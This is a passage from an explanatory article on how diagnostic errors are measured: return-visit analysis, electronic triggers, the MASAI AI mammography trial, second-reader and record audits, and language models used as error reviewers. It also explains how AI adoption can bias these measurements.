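Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, dealt with this problem by counting every earlier visit and subtracting the number expected by coincidence. They studied 302,837 emergency admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 and over between 2016 and 2019, for ten dangerous conditions including stroke, heart attack and meningitis. In 13,550 cases (4.5%), an emergency department had discharged the patient in the previous nine days. They ignored visits on the day of admission or the day before, because most were probably transfers between hospitals or duplicate records.

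Older people visit emergency departments often, so some of these patients would have visited one anyway. To find out how many, the researchers took other Medicare patients with similar health risks, picked a random date for each, and checked for an emergency discharge in the nine days before it. They found one for 1.2% of the comparison patients.

**adjusted rate = observed rate − expected rate = 4.5% − 1.2% ≈ 3.2%**

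The published figures are rounded. More than a quarter of the apparent misses were therefore probably coincidences, although the calculation can't show which ones. Subtracting the expected rate matters more over longer periods. Among stroke patients, 9.7% had an emergency discharge in the 30 days before admission, but the expected rate was 4.0%, leaving an excess of 5.7 percentage points.

The adjusted rate was 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain, 10.9% for meningitis or encephalitis and 15.6% for spinal abscess, an infection near the spinal cord. For all ten conditions together, the rate rose with the length of the period chosen, from 3.2% over nine days to 4.0% over 14 days and 5.3% over 30 days.

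Even after the subtraction, 3.2% is a rate of potential errors. The random dates show how often similar people visit an emergency department when they are not about to be admitted. Someone with a developing infection may visit before any doctor could have recognised the disease, and that visit adds to the adjusted rate even though nobody missed an opportunity to diagnose it. Lin and colleagues had no access to medical records and write that reviewing them remains essential for confirming an error.

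Their results on deaths show another way to misread later outcomes. Over all ten conditions, 15.7% of patients with a potential error died within 30 days of admission, compared with 14.9% of the others. But among patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, 25.3% of those with a potential error died, compared with 36.3% of the others. Doctors probably miss mild bleeds more often than severe ones, which would make a missed diagnosis look protective. In earlier studies limited to the mildest bleeds, misdiagnosed patients did worse.

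AI could make this pattern harder to interpret. If a program helped doctors catch mild bleeds, the bleeds they still missed would be more severe on average, and the death rate among missed cases would rise even though the program was saving lives.

### Checking the records that a computer flags

Hospitals can also use later events to choose which records a clinician should read. Khan and colleagues describe electronic triggers, algorithms that search health records for warning signs such as an unexpected return visit. Unlike SPADE, which uses statistics to establish that errors occurred, a trigger only flags cases for human review.

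*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (Mahajan, White and colleagues, 2025) tested three triggers at five US children's emergency departments. The triggers flagged children who returned and were admitted within ten days, who moved to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, or who died within 24 hours of arriving. Reviewers screened 2,937 flagged records and set aside 95% as unlikely to involve an error, often because the illness had progressed. They read the other 151 closely and found a missed opportunity in diagnosis in 76, just over half of which had harmed the child.

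The five departments handled about 388,000 visits a year. The reviewers read only a sample of the return visits, but scaling up their results suggests that the triggers would have helped them find roughly 250 missed opportunities, or 0.06% of all visits. Mahajan and colleagues cite an error rate of about 5% for adult outpatient visits. A difference that large suggests that most errors never set off a trigger, even though children's emergency care may well be safer than adult outpatient care.

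Hospitals are starting to use AI for this search too. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* reports that recent AI triggers flag many records that contain no error. It proposes having a language model extract the diagnoses, then using SPADE to discard cases where the early symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease. This might find more errors for the same amount of human work. But if a hospital introduced it together with a diagnostic program, its chance of detecting errors would change at the same time as its error rate, and it could record more errors even if it made fewer.

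### Interval cancers

In cancer screening, the counterpart to a return visit is an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, usually because the patient has noticed a symptom. Many interval cancers do not result from diagnostic errors. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of them on the previous mammogram. The rest were presumably too faint to see or had not yet developed.

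Researchers can test an AI program on old mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* reports that its system reviewed mammograms from 125,000 women and detected 25% of the interval cancers that the original readers had missed. The share prevented in practice may not be much higher than this, because a radiologist would have to agree with each warning. To learn how many interval cancers AI prevents, researchers have to use it in live screening and count the interval cancers that follow.

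### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, did this in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19 of them (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Because assignment was random, the group screened without AI provides a direct measure of the interval cancer rate to expect without AI.

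Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for them. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that this reduced readings from 109,692 to 61,248. The researchers then counted interval cancers over about two years.

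| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was at least acceptably close to the old one. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard rate. The ratio of the AI rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI met this criterion. A screening programme like Sweden's could therefore cut its readings by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers.

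The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the result does not establish that AI reduces them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result in absolute terms, as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time.

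Much of the coverage presented the gap as an established effect. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which accurately describes the difference between 82 and 93. But ecancer wrote that AI reduces later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, referred to "significant decreases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a Barcelona radiologist called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. ScienceBlog, however, pointed out that the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse.

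CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a new English programme, much larger than MASAI, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If a trial of that size divided the women evenly and found the same rates of cancers between screenings as MASAI, the confidence interval would narrow to roughly 0.78 to 0.99, barely enough to establish a reduction.

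### Sensitivity and overdiagnosis

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), unlike the difference in interval cancers. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It can therefore rise when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall, so the difference does not prove that AI helped radiologists catch more of the cancers that matter.

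Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity. A harmless cancer adds to both the top and the bottom of this fraction if screening detects it, but to neither if screening misses it, because it never causes symptoms. In an invented example, 100 women have cancers that would cause symptoms before the next screen, and standard screening finds 74 of them.

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
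|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| AI finds 6 more of the 100 cancers | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| AI finds 30 harmless cancers instead | 104 | 26 | 80% |

Sensitivity rises to 80% either way, but in the last row AI prevents no interval cancers and 30 women face treatment they do not need. Specificity would not reveal the problem, because the harmless cancers count as true positives.

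MASAI's results fall between the last two rows. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in total in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would rarely create a gap of 65. The group screened without AI therefore probably has undiscovered cancers that account for most of the gap. Some of these would be found at a later screen or cause symptoms after the two years, which would mean that screening with AI found similar cancers earlier. Others would never cause harm.

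The type of cancer gives some indication of which is more likely. In-situ cancers, unlike invasive ones, have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and many never would. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that sensitivity for in-situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Combining those percentages with the published counts gives the following breakdown.

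| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, found at screening | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| Invasive, interval | 75 | 89 | −14 |
| In situ, found at screening | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| In situ, interval | 7 | 4 | +3 |

Most of the additional cancers found with AI were invasive, and there were fewer invasive interval cancers, as would be expected if AI were finding dangerous disease early. Screening with AI also found about 50% more in-situ cancers, but the number of in-situ interval cancers did not fall.

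Invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types fell from 59 to 43, and those larger than 20 mm fell from 48 to 38. These comparisons are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions. A rough calculation from the counts puts the ratio for aggressive types between 0.49 and 1.08, so chance could explain that difference too. The results for luminal A cancers, which are invasive but tend to grow slowly, looked more like those for in-situ cancers. ScienceBlog reports that AI increased detection of luminal A cancers by 21% without reducing the number that appeared between screens.

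Estimates of overdiagnosis from other studies leave a wide range for how many of MASAI's additional cancers are harmless. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* describes a study of more than 57,000 women in the UK, which estimated that 3.7% to 9.5% of cancers found at screening were overdiagnosed. At those rates, only 3 to 7 of MASAI's 76 additional cancers would be harmless, but the cancers that only AI finds may differ from the average. For in-situ disease alone, *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* cites estimates from 20% to 91%, which would mean 5 to 21 of the 23 additional in-situ cases.

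Kristina Lång, who led the trial, views the increase favourably. In Healio's *Q&A* (2025), Lång said that it was mainly in small invasive cancers, including aggressive ones that had not yet spread, and that finding in-situ cancers before they become invasive was a further benefit. Lång also wants continued monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI. The counts support Lång's claim about invasive cancer better than the claim about in-situ disease.

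Two of the three US radiologists whom Hall interviewed pointed out that the trial covered only one round of screening, so nobody knows whether the benefits will last. Wendie Berg and Amy Patel, two of the three, also questioned how well the results apply elsewhere, and noted that in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. A commentary in the New Statesman (2025) criticised the English programme for concentrating on productivity, and argued that studying whether AI can identify tumours that don't need treatment would be a more important use of the money.

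The next round of screening should help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous, if researchers interpret it carefully. If AI found cancers early, women screened without it should have more cancers at their next screen, and the totals should even out. But Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI. If women from the group without AI have AI-supported screening next time, it may find harmless cancers in them too. The totals would then even out whether or not the extra cancers were dangerous.

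### Errors with no later outcome

These methods cannot detect a missed diagnosis that does no further harm. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain have a major stroke within 90 days. SPADE can therefore detect at most one in five of these missed diagnoses. If AI mainly helped doctors diagnose patients who would have recovered anyway, the actual number of errors could fall substantially while SPADE showed almost no change.

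SPADE is also poorly suited to slow diseases. Untreated diabetes or high blood pressure causes harm over years, so there is no cluster of emergencies soon after the missed diagnosis. Cancer and tuberculosis are intermediate cases. Researchers may be able to detect delayed diagnoses from a pattern, such as an unusual number of visits to a family doctor in the six months before a cancer diagnosis, but not from a single return visit.

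Some patients return to a different hospital, and a single hospital's records don't include those visits. Liberman and Newman-Toker cite a study of five health systems in which 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to another system. In a study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients went to another hospital. Medicare's records cover visits to any hospital. Lin and colleagues' count also omits patients who die at home before returning.

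Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital can still track its own trend, because its count of errors will rise and fall with the true rate even if the count is always too low. That is reasonable as long as the share of patients who go elsewhere stays constant. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 100 patients who later need admission, and 37 of them go to a competitor, so it records 63 errors. If the number who go elsewhere rose to 50, perhaps because a symptom-checking app had started directing people to the nearest hospital, recorded errors would fall by 21% with no change in the doctors' care.

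AI can also change which cases SPADE counts. SPADE usually starts with patients doctors sent home, so it misses stroke patients admitted with the wrong diagnosis. A program that led doctors to admit more dizzy patients would therefore reduce the count even if the doctors still failed to recognise the strokes. Software that chooses billing codes could also reduce it by recording a specific stomach complaint where a doctor would have written "dizziness", because researchers searching for dizziness would no longer find the visit.

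In screening, an additional test can prevent an interval cancer without anyone reading the mammogram better. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial among women with negative mammograms whom an AI program had rated as high risk. Those who had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. This could benefit the women, but a programme that adopted the approach could no longer use interval cancers alone to judge how often its radiologists overlook tumours on mammograms.

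## Second opinions and record review

Autopsies, claims and return visits mostly reveal errors that later caused problems. An audit can also find errors in patients who recovered, because another clinician reviews the case regardless of the outcome. For a scan or tissue sample, a second expert rereads the original. Most other diagnoses have no scan or sample to reread, so trained reviewers read the medical record and score how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Both kinds of audit work best when the second judgment is independent of the first, and AI can weaken that independence.

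### Reading the same image twice

*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes how one group of radiologists reviewed and scored their colleagues' past cases. The original radiologist had to look again at the images and report for any case scored 2, 3 or 4, and a committee examined every case scored 3 or 4. The reviewers completed 1,705 of their 2,241 assigned reviews, and one reviewer completed only 26%. If reviewers tend to skip difficult scans, an audit like this will miss some of the errors most worth finding.

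The error rates from such studies vary widely. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a rate of 33% for films that all contained an abnormality and about 4% for ordinary practice, where most films are normal. The same radiologist could produce both figures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal, and the radiologist misses a third of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The total is 33 misses and 9 false alarms, an error rate of 4.2%.

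In breast screening, a second reader finds cancers that the first reader missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists independently read each of 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's additional recalls led to 82 more. The first readers had therefore missed 12% of the cancers the two readers found, or about one cancer per 1,200 mammograms.

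The rate also depends on which disagreements count and who does the rereading. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 emergency scans that trainees had reported overnight. Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, but only 1.8% had a major discrepancy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study in which specialist neuroradiologists reread scans that general radiologists had reported and found major discrepancies in 13%. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies, with discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. Yee's *Second image interpretations change patient management* reports rates from 19.7% for trauma scans to 43.8% for body scans. A hospital whose discrepancy rate halves after it adopts AI therefore has to show that it audited a similar mix of cases, with similar reviewers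 and the same threshold for a discrepancy.

### Why a disagreement may not be an error

When two radiologists disagree, the second may be wrong. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, specialists disagreed with 26.2% of outside reports. Where pathology results later settled the question, the specialist's reading was more accurate in 82% of examinations. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal scans without seeing the earlier reports. They had a major disagreement with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases, because competent radiologists can reasonably differ.

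Hindsight bias affects rereading too. In a study that Brady cites, radiologists reread old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. Telling reviewers the outcome could nearly double an audit's count of missed cancers.

Two readers can agree on a diagnosis and both be wrong, for example because they overlooked the same tumour. Comparing the errors that two reviewers find can help researchers estimate how many both missed, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how independent the reviewers are.

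### Scoring the medical record

Record reviewers often use a questionnaire called the Safer Dx instrument, which applies the missed-opportunity definition of error. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) tested the original version, which has 12 statements for the reviewer to rate from 1 to 6. Some cover whether the documented history or examination pointed to a diagnosis that the doctor had not considered, and others cover whether the doctor ignored warning signs or misread a test. A physician using the instrument on 389 records identified 71% of the errors that earlier reviewers had found and cleared 90% of the records that they had cleared. These percentages measure agreement with the earlier reviewers, who may have been wrong.

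The revised version has 13 items, which the reviewer rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last item gives the overall verdict. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) counted a score of 5 or more on this item as an error, 3 or 4 as unsure, and 2 or less as no error. Two internists independently reviewed the records of 347 randomly selected patients at five Swiss hospitals. They read each record in chronological order to limit hindsight bias, then took disagreements and unsure cases to senior internists.

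The study found a diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and 43 of them were judged to have suffered some harm as a result. Most of the errors were in cases where the two reviewers had initially disagreed.

| Reviewers' first verdicts | Patients | Errors after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Both said error | 18 | 18 |
| Both said no error | 279 | 0 |
| Both were unsure | 2 | 0 |
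| They disagreed | 48 | 32 |

The last column adds up to 50, two fewer than the total that Marx and colleagues report. The error rate would have been 5% if the study had counted only the cases in which both reviewers independently found an error, and 19% if it had also counted every disagreement. The way a hospital settles disagreements between reviewers can therefore change its measured error rate more than most improvements in care would.

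The reviewers gave the same verdict in 86% of cases, which sounds reassuring, but two people who say "no error" about nearly every record will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was only 0.43, while another measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.84. The two use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. The published values imply chance agreement of about 76% for kappa and about 14% for AC1. Marx and colleagues included AC1 because many statisticians consider it more suitable when one verdict is very common. However, a high AC1 is only weak evidence that reviewers can agree on which cases are errors.

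In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), pairs of experienced family doctors independently reviewed 2,064 consultations in English general practice. At least one reviewer found a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35 of those (17%). Agreement did not improve with practice, falling from 20% in the first half of the reviews to 13% in the second. After discussing the flagged cases, the pairs agreed that 89 consultations (4.3% of the total) contained a missed opportunity. They did not discuss consultations that neither reviewer had flagged, so any missed opportunity that both had overlooked was not counted.

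### Reviewers who see an earlier answer

An auditor who knows the first diagnosis may be drawn towards it. Joann Elmore and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 149 pathologists and biopsies from 90 patients (Healio, 2022). The pathologists first diagnosed the biopsies without seeing anyone else's opinion. More than a year later, dermatopathologists received the same images with an experienced colleague's diagnosis, and their own diagnoses shifted towards it. Some of them abandoned a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). The results were similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so asking reviewers to ignore the first diagnosis is probably not enough.

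The effect also appears in routine practice. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, where some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hid it. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. There was no similar effect when the first reader had cleared the woman. On these figures, an audit that showed its reviewers the first decision would record about one-seventh fewer disagreements over recalled women, even if the first readers were no more accurate.

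Other differences between the centres may explain part of this gap. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see. Hiding the first decision had no clear effect on the number of cancers found.

Both studies concern human opinions, so we can only infer that AI output would sway auditors in the same way. AHRQ warns that clinicians who review AI output are prone to automation bias, but it draws on research about automation in general, not audits. Auditors might overlook an error if the program's output matched the doctor's reading, or find a missed faint tumour less excusable if the program had marked it.

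### Reviewers who use the same AI

Hiding the AI's original output from a reviewer does little good if the reviewer then puts the case into the same program. Suppose a hospital makes 100 errors, 50 by doctors on their own and 50 by doctors who accepted a wrong suggestion from the program, and that reviewers working alone would find 60% of each kind. With the program's help, they might find more of the errors doctors made on their own, because the program often has the right answer, but fewer of those it suggested.

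| | Errors made | Found without AI | Found with the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own errors | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Errors the AI suggested | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 55 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the total can be misleading. The total hardly changes, even though the program's apparent share of the errors falls from half to about a quarter. A different program would help only if it made different mistakes.

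None of the audit studies discussed here tested for this risk. Some indirect evidence suggests that a second AI may add little. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, researchers added an AI "critic" to a program that diagnosed patients from their records. The program was right in 87.1% of cases with the critic and 88.4% without it. The experiment did not include a human auditor, who might have used the critic's objections better than the program did.

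### Notes drafted by AI

Many clinicians now use AI to draft their notes, sometimes from a recording of the consultation. This matters for audits because the Safer Dx instrument relies heavily on the documentation. Reviewers using it judge, for example, whether the possible diagnoses listed at the first assessment included the correct one. If a program adds a long list of possibilities to the note and the doctor signs it without considering them, the reviewer may conclude that the doctor's reasoning was sound, even though the same mistake would have looked worse in a short handwritten note.

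A draft note can also leave out the clue that would have exposed the error. If a patient mentions calf pain and the note omits it, a reviewer has less reason to ask why nobody checked for a blood clot.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared physicians' ward-round records for poisoned patients with records generated by two language models, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Evaluators judged that 8 of 256 DeepSeek records, 5 of 256 ChatGPT records and 2 of 256 physician records had a high potential for harm. The serious faults included leaving out critical examination findings. The paper reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the evidence that the models did worse is weak. The study did not test whether the omissions would mislead an auditor.

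Doctors may be less able to fill gaps in the record afterwards. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on AI to write their notes may remember less about their patients, because people retain information better when they produce it themselves. Interviewing them would then be less useful in an audit. This argument also rests on general psychology.

AI-drafted notes might instead help auditors. A program that records everything the patient says could preserve a symptom that a hurried doctor would have left out, so reviewers would find more missed opportunities. It's hard to say which effect is larger until someone compares audits of the same consultations using both kinds of note.

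### Protecting the audit, and what it costs

Blinding is the best-tested safeguard. Reviewers of scans can work without seeing the original report, the outcome or any AI output. They should also not know whether a case dates from before or after the hospital adopted AI, so cases from the two periods need to be mixed. Blinding produces more disagreements to settle, and in live screening it can affect patients. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without a third reader in which blinded double reading raised sensitivity from 76% to 83%. But benign results from one type of needle biopsy also rose, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women screened. A later audit avoids much of this burden on patients because it need not send every disagreement for a biopsy.

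Record reviewers can't be fully blind, because they have to see what the doctor did in order to judge it. They can still read in chronological order, as Marx and colleagues' reviewers did, and commit to their own diagnosis before opening the later pages.

Asking reviewers to work without AI removes the risk that they will repeat the program's mistakes, but they may overlook errors that a good program would have helped them find. That may be acceptable for a comparison over time, because a steady detection probability matters more than a high one.

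Reviewers can also rely less on the doctor's note and more on original data such as images, laboratory results and vital signs. This takes longer, and it cannot recover an examination finding that nobody wrote down. A recording of the consultation would at least show what the patient said, but hospitals would need to obtain consent and store the recording securely, and someone would have to listen to it.

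A third expert can settle disagreements but may also be wrong. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* studied 240 skin lesions of the kind that includes melanoma. Misclassification was lowest when all three reviewers were specialists and every lesion received a second opinion. But no strategy much reduced the variation in diagnoses of the earliest melanomas. For cases like these, an audit should report that experts disagree instead of choosing one diagnosis.

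### AI as the reviewer

The main limit on human review is time. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency physicians took a median of five minutes to review a record. At that speed, one physician would need about 4,200 hours to read every record once in a department with 50,000 visits a year. AI could read them all, including those of patients who never came back, and apply the same instructions to each.

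Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in simulated discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.8% of the errors, compared with an average of 47.8% for cancer specialists. But planted errors may be easier to spot than a doctor's real misjudgment, and a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a program that flagged every summary would detect 100%.

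Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which contained an error in one note and was correct in the other. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the note with the error and clear the other, without seeing them side by side. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, but 13 of the models did worse because they tended to give both notes the same verdict. The models often quoted the sentence that mattered and still judged it wrongly. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

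Marks and colleagues tested six commercial models on the records of 288 emergency patients who had either returned and been admitted within 72 hours or moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Physicians found a missed opportunity in 39 of the records. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranked records by their likelihood of error, ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 across the models and the two groups of patients. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

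GPT-5 mini agreed most with the physicians but was one of the least useful models for finding errors. Its agreement with individual physicians, measured by AC1, averaged 0.75, close to the 0.78 between physicians, but it found only 10 of the 39 missed opportunities. Claude Sonnet 4 found 28 but also flagged 103 of the 249 records that physicians had cleared, and its AC1 was 0.31. Because errors were uncommon, a program that always answered "no error" would have matched the final verdict in 86% of cases, while two physicians agreed with each other in only 82%. A hospital that chose an AI reviewer for its agreement with doctors could therefore get one that rarely reports errors.

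Marks and colleagues recommend using AI to choose which records physicians should read. They estimate that this would have cut one physician's review time from 24 hours to 12.2 while still catching at least 80% of the errors. The estimate may be optimistic, because they picked the best model and threshold for each group using the same cases on which they measured the time saved. They last used the models in March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

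An AI reviewer can also learn to miss the errors that human reviewers miss. Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, trained a simpler program on the words in hospital notes, using earlier reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers. Reviewers had found errors in 7.4% of the patients, compared with about 24% of those the program flagged, so the program made the search roughly three times as efficient. But a program trained this way learns to find the errors that reviewers recognise, and has no examples of those they always miss.

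In a before-and-after comparison, a hospital can run the same version of an AI reviewer on records from both periods, so the standard of review does not drift as a human reviewer's can. The comparison would still be unfair if doctors wrote the earlier notes and AI drafted the later ones, because the model might detect errors more easily in one kind of note than in the other.

The hospital would therefore need physicians to check, without AI assistance, a random sample of the records that the AI had cleared in both periods. This is slow work. Claude Sonnet 4 cleared 98 records of patients who returned within 72 hours, and three of those records contained an error. A physician who spent five minutes on each record would read for nearly three hours per error found.

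## Estimating the errors that no check caught

A hospital can estimate how many errors its checks missed by reading a random sample of cleared records, though this is slow. Researchers can also compare the errors that two reviewers found, model how often two diagnoses agree, or plant cases whose answers they already know. All of these methods can give badly wrong totals when their assumptions fail, and AI advice can cause some of those failures.

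### Weighting a random sample

Suppose a hospital's checks flag 500 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers read all 500 and find 100 errors. They also read a random sample of 475 (5%) of the other 9,500 cases and find four errors. Each sampled case represents 20 unflagged cases, so the four errors represent an estimated 80 that the checks missed.

**estimated errors = errors among flagged cases + errors in the sample × (unflagged cases ÷ cases sampled)**

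The estimated total is 100 + 4 × (9,500 ÷ 475) = 180 errors, of which the checks caught 100, or 56%. Without the sample, the hospital would have known about only those 100. Mahajan and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common diagnostic errors are overall, because their reviewers read only records that a trigger had flagged.

The weak point is that four cases carry almost half of the total. One more or one fewer would change it by 20. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give a formula for the uncertainty in this kind of audit:

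**standard error = unflagged cases × √[(1 − f) × p × (1 − p) ÷ (m − 1)]**

Here *m* is the number of cases sampled, *f* is the share of unflagged cases in the sample, and *p* is the share of sampled cases with an error. The standard error is 39 errors. With so few errors in the sample, an exact calculation is safer. It gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 200 unflagged errors, or 120 to 300 in total. If AI reduced the true total from 180 to 140, the hospital probably could not detect the change. Reading half of the unflagged cases would cut the standard error to about 9. But at five minutes a record, the pace that Marks and colleagues measured, it would take about 400 hours instead of 40.

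If reviewers found no errors in the sample of 475 records, that result would still be compatible with as many as 71 errors among the 9,500, by the method Tang and colleagues use when a sample contains no errors.

Tang and colleagues tested their approach on an algorithm that searches health records for recurrences of breast cancer. Reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the researchers knew that the algorithm detected 63% of recurrences within three years. They then set this figure aside and repeatedly estimated it using random samples of 125 unflagged charts. The estimates averaged 66%, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%. Sampling more heavily from patients with higher risk scores did not consistently improve the estimates.

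An audit can sample some groups more heavily than others if it weights the results to match. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of the labels language models gave to 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity test. Reviewers checked 90 tasks, deliberately including many from suspicious categories, and found two wrong labels, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both errors came from a category that made up 149 of the 1,400 tasks, and weighting lowered the estimated rate to 0.85%. The paper does not treat this as an upper limit, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

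Hospitals may be tempted to judge their checks by the error rate among the cases that nobody reviewed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers, shows how that rate depends on the others:

**error rate among unreviewed cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of cases reviewed)**

Leaving aside the random sample, the hospital in the example reviews 5% of cases and catches 56% of errors. Its overall error rate is 1.8%, so about 0.84% of its unreviewed cases contain an error. If AI halved the overall error rate, the rate among unreviewed cases would halve too, even though the checks were no better at finding errors.

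### When the diagnosis decides who gets the definitive test

Verification bias arises when a test result influences which patients receive the reference standard, and researchers treat those patients as if they represented everyone. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

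| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans stand for 400. Allowing for this, the scan found 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, while its specificity rises from 58% to 91%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised this correction:

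**corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)**

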